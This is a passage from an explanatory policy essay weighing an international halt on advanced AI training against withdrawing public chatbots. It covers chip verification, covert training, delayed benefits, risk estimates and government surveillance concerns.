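Casar answers companies that oppose a pause without a treaty by saying that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own appetite for risk. This is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't address what happens if China continues. Sanders has a better answer. He told the Associated Press, in remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times, that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons and that America could do something similar now. But AI chips, unlike missiles, also have everyday uses, such as helping people with their homework,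 so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

A country might also sign the agreement and train a model secretly. Scher and colleagues reply that advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and people with rare skills. This answer is reasonable as long as training still needs both. They concede that new methods could weaken their argument, so they would prefer the agreement to start soon.

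A country that openly left the agreement would still have its chips and could start training quickly. If everyone had scrapped their chips and the factories that made them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips despite this risk, so that people could keep using existing AI, including chatbots.

A halt would also delay benefits. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and today's chatbots would remain available, but people might have to wait decades for a much better general-purpose tutor or research assistant. The restrictions would end only once certain conditions were met, such as years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

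Whether this delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and few people who believed the risk was that high would disagree. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most gave a lower chance.

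Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, because otherwise the world would get the surveillance without avoiding that danger.

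### Which act suits which worry

A research halt does little for people whom chatbots are harming now. If Lark gives a 14-year-old dangerous advice, a ban on training its next model would leave Lark available. The ban could even prolong the danger, because the next model might have been safer. Withdrawing Lark or barring children from using it would deal with the problem directly.

Withdrawing a chatbot does little to reduce the risk that people lose control of future AI systems. Larkspur could close Lark and still train a more capable model, perhaps with extra chips. Its researchers could also keep using Large, its best model, to write code and design experiments. Someone worried about this risk should care more about what happens inside Larkspur than about whether the public can use its chatbot.

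Some people already rely on chatbots too much, and more might do so if chatbots became better company or better at homework. Withdrawing chatbots would reduce today's dependence, while halting research might stop it from getting worse. Similarly, a research halt would prevent job losses caused by more capable models, but employers could keep finding new uses for existing ones.

People who worry about both present and future harm could support withdrawing chatbots and halting research, but the order matters. If a government withdrew chatbots first, companies might use the freed chips for training. Halting research first would give the government more time to decide about chatbots, though users would remain exposed to any harm from them in the meantime.

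If a dangerous model already exists, stopping new training is no longer enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* explains that governments would then need to restrict how people run it. If that model also powered a chatbot, they would have to withdraw the chatbot or move it to a safer model.
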